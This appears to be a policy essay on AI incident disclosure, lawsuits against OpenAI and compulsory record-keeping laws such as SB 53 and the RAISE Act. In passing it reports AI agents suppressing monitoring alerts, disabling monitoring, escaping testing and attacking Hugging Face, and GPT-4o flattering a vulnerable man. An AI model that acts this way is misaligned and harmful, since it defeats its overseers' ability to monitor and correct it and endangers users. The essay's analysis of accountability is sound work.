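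On 16 September OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, together with six reports on concerning behaviour from the previous six months. Fried and Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that the company was also introducing a new process for staff to report safety issues internally. The framework is voluntary, and it appeared less than two weeks after the Reuters story. Bad publicity after the 2021 leaks pushed Meta to restrict its research, but it seems to have pushed OpenAI to publish more, perhaps because the complaint this time was about secrecy.

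### How officials used the disclosures

In August the Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) drew up a subpoena that defined the incident by reference to two published accounts, OpenAI's blog post as it stood on 6 August and Hugging Face's technical timeline as it stood on 19 August. The subpoena covers every event described in either document and anything related to those events. Each detail in the blog post therefore widened the subpoena, as a lawyer who wanted to limit future demands would notice.

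California sued OpenAI on 16 November. Attorney General Rob Bonta mainly claims that the company misled the public about its safeguards and that its unsafe testing is a public nuisance, a legal wrong that harms the community at large. Part of his evidence comes from OpenAI's own publications. Boone reports that he cited OpenAI's October disclosure that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. He also cited a research report from a month later, which found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable.

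He also alleges that about 1,200 agents used a message board and that about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026). METR had published those figures in August.

California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* quotes current and former employees who had warned of a meaningful risk of catastrophic loss of control in the near future.

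Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), filed for a private plaintiff, alleges that OpenAI's GPT-4o model exploited a man's deteriorating mental state. The lawyers quote OpenAI's later admission that the model's answers had been "overly supportive but disingenuous". They also quote a warning from the company's safety researchers that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", to show that the company knew of the danger. Both statements were already public, so the lawyers did not need discovery to obtain them.

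The attorneys general are also suing OpenAI over what it did not disclose, so a company can't avoid legal risk just by not publishing. Bonta argues that nobody can tell how far OpenAI's violations extend because the company has not been transparent. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight other states sued on 14 October in separate but coordinated cases, with large identical passages. A LessWrong user compared the complaints in *Vinyas's Shortform* (2026) and found that most of the other states treat OpenAI's hiding of such incidents from ChatGPT users as a form of deception. Some ask the courts to order the company to disclose incidents.

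Claims of deception could work on AI developers like the penalty for not testing in the heater example, if courts accept them.

OpenAI kept publishing disclosures after the legal pressure began. Its October report on disabled monitoring came out days after California served a subpoena on 30 September, and its November research report followed the eight states' lawsuits. This is the best evidence against a strong chilling effect, at least on finished publications. It is too early to know whether California's own lawsuit had any effect, since fewer than three weeks had passed by early December. A slow decline would probably appear first in the number and detail of the reports OpenAI publishes under its new framework.

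Bonta alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI says that it has engaged constructively with his office, and points to its technical report, the independent report it commissioned and the organisations it notified (Smalley 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). No judge has ruled on the dispute.

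Vinyas thought that if OpenAI had stonewalled, its public statements about the importance of transparency could hardly be in good faith. That may be too harsh, since a company can sincerely want to share findings with other researchers and still fight to keep its raw messages from opponents. Reports and messages differ as evidence, though, because lawyers can review a technical report before publication, whereas a message an engineer sends during an incident shows who knew what, and when.

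According to Bonta, OpenAI also told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The September framework came with six reports. The two numbers may rest on different definitions, but OpenAI evidently keeps some record of its failures if it can produce the larger one. In the terms of the earlier cases, OpenAI is accused of withholding information it has, rather than deliberately limiting what it knows.

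### The argument for compulsory records

All of this disclosure has been voluntary. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue that governments should require it.

Casper and colleagues divide regulation into two kinds. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, as a ban on an ingredient limits what a food company may sell. Process regulation governs how developers do their work, as a nutrition label rule does for food companies. Opponents of AI regulation often say that the evidence of harm is too thin to justify it. Casper and colleagues accept that thin evidence can be a reason to delay substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those rules would produce the missing evidence.

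Nine of the 15 objectives are duties to register or document something, including risk assessments, security measures and plans for shutting a system down. Two more are meant to keep the documents from becoming perfunctory. The public would see redacted versions, the authorities would see full ones, and courts could compare a defendant's documentation with that of its competitors.

Casper and colleagues adopt a version of the "6D effect", with an extra D, which is the idea that a written warning pushes a company to act because a jury may later read it. They argue that without a legal duty to write, the same prospect gives companies a reason to write nothing. Their example is advice that the legal website FindLaw published in 2016, which describes an engineer who emails a supervisor about a possible design flaw and whose email then implicates the company "when a lawsuit arises". They note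 that FindLaw wrote "when" rather than "if".

If the law requires every developer to produce a risk assessment, having one no longer makes a company look worse than its rivals. The requirement also makes it easier for a plaintiff to show that a company failed to assess a risk, because she would need only to point to a late or missing assessment.

The evidence here that companies suppress records comes from the FindLaw article and *Grimshaw*, neither of which measures how often it happens. But the case for requiring records does not depend heavily on whether companies suppress them. Microsoft never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in early 2023, and Casper and colleagues attribute this to public relations. A duty to report would have applied regardless of Microsoft's motive.

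Casper and colleagues acknowledge that developers may find the paperwork burdensome, but note that the largest have already promised to do most of it. Others fear that the documents would lead to stricter rules or liability. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers, and that a democracy should not be protected from learning about the products it uses.

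A February 2025 survey of seven jurisdictions found that the United States had enacted almost none of the 15 objectives. None of the seven had enacted the objective of letting courts compare developers' documents. Legislators have since acted on several of the others.

### What developers now have to write

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) set out principles for state law at the request of Governor Gavin Newsom, who had vetoed a stricter AI bill. It recommended that developers publish information about their systems, along with outside evaluation, whistleblower protection and a system for reporting incidents. This came close to the position of Casper and colleagues, who had criticised an earlier article led by Bommasani as vague.

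Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. It applies most fully to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, follows a similar model. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers can sign it to show compliance with the EU's binding AI Act. The White House accord of September 2026 consists of voluntary commitments.

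| | What companies must write | Who sees it | Could plaintiffs obtain it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Safety framework and a report on each new model | The public | Yes |
| SB 53 | Incident reports; summaries of risks from internal use | California's Office of Emergency Services | Probably, from the company |
| RAISE Act | Safety framework | The public | Yes |
| RAISE Act | Incident reports within 72 hours | A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services | Probably, from the company |
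| EU code | Safety framework, model reports, incident reports | The EU's AI Office | Possibly, after a dispute over EU confidentiality rules |
| White House accord | Audits by outside firms | The company, at least | Depends on the purpose of the audit |

Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, and then follow it. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The developer may redact trade secrets and security details but must keep the unredacted version for five years. Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

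The state's copies of reports sent to the Office of Emergency Services are exempt from California's public records law, so a journalist cannot get them through a records request. A plaintiff who sued a developer could probably still demand the company's own copy in discovery, because SB 53 contains nothing like the federal patient-safety law's ban on using such reports in court.

Under the EU code, nearly all disclosures go to officials. Signatories have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, according to The Next Web. OpenAI has signed the code. American judges can order a company to produce documents that it also gave to a foreign regulator, though they take foreign confidentiality rules into account.

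Outside audits are the least settled area. Reuters reported on 3 December 2026 that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year, with minimum standards for internal controls to follow by 31 January 2027. A company that had promised the government an audit would find it hard to shield the report as work product because, like Capital One's breach report, it would have been written even without a lawsuit. The company's lawyers may therefore ask the auditors to write less, as many breach lawyers now ask investigators to do.

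Each of these regimes leaves out a good deal. SB 53 requires developers to report a loss of control that causes death or injury. They must also report a model that deceives them to escape controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face attack, so whether it was reportable would depend on how one reads the deception provision. The Next Web points out that the wiki incident does not fit cleanly into any of the EU code's categories.

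*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) uses a broader definition that includes events that could have caused harm. This definition would capture more near misses, but it would also give companies more room to argue about what could have happened and more reason to avoid recording guesses about it.

### The objection that lawyers will write the documents

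A law can much more easily require a company to produce a document than make that document frank. Regulators, plaintiffs and journalists will read a company's safety framework, so lawyers will draft it, probably as warily as General Motors worded its ignition-switch bulletin.

The California lawsuit is another reason for caution. Bonta alleges that OpenAI failed to set up the continuous monitoring that its Preparedness Framework, a published safety policy, called for. If a judge agrees, OpenAI will be worse off for promising monitoring than a rival that promised nothing. SB 53 creates the same problem because it requires developers to follow whatever safety policies they publish. A developer that commits to "appropriate monitoring" faces less legal risk than one that commits to reviewing every agent's actions within an hour, although the second promise is far more useful to the public.

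Casper and colleagues would answer that courts should compare developers' frameworks. A developer whose framework includes less about monitoring than its competitors' would then look careless. The comparison would help as long as at least one large company writes specific commitments, but not if they all settle on the same cautious wording, which their lawyers would have good reason to recommend.

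Compulsory risk assessments might have the same mixed effect as the Federal Reserve's transcripts. The assessments might become more thorough on the subjects the law lists, while employees raise awkward doubts by phone instead of in writing.

Still, lawyer-written paperwork is more useful than it looks if someone can check it against other records. The District of Columbia and the states could accuse Meta of misleading the public because they had both its public statements and its internal research. A published framework gives investigators a statement to compare with the engineers' messages, and SB 53 separately forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But investigators can make that comparison only if the messages exist, and none of these regimes requires companies to keep minutes of safety meetings or a list of the studies that managers refused.

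One duty in SB 53 would produce a record closer to the heater engineer's March email, a warning from the person who saw the problem, in that person's own words. Large developers must give employees who assess serious risks a way to report dangers anonymously, and the law protects these employees from retaliation. The company must update the person who reported the danger each month on its investigation and brief its directors and officers every quarter, so it would have to keep writing about its response.

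The channel covers only catastrophic dangers and certain breaches of the Act, so a concern that a chatbot upsets teenagers would usually fall outside it. A developer could also route the reports through its legal department and claim they are privileged requests for advice. That claim looks fairly weak under the primary purpose test because the law requires the company to run the channel, but no court has yet ruled on it.
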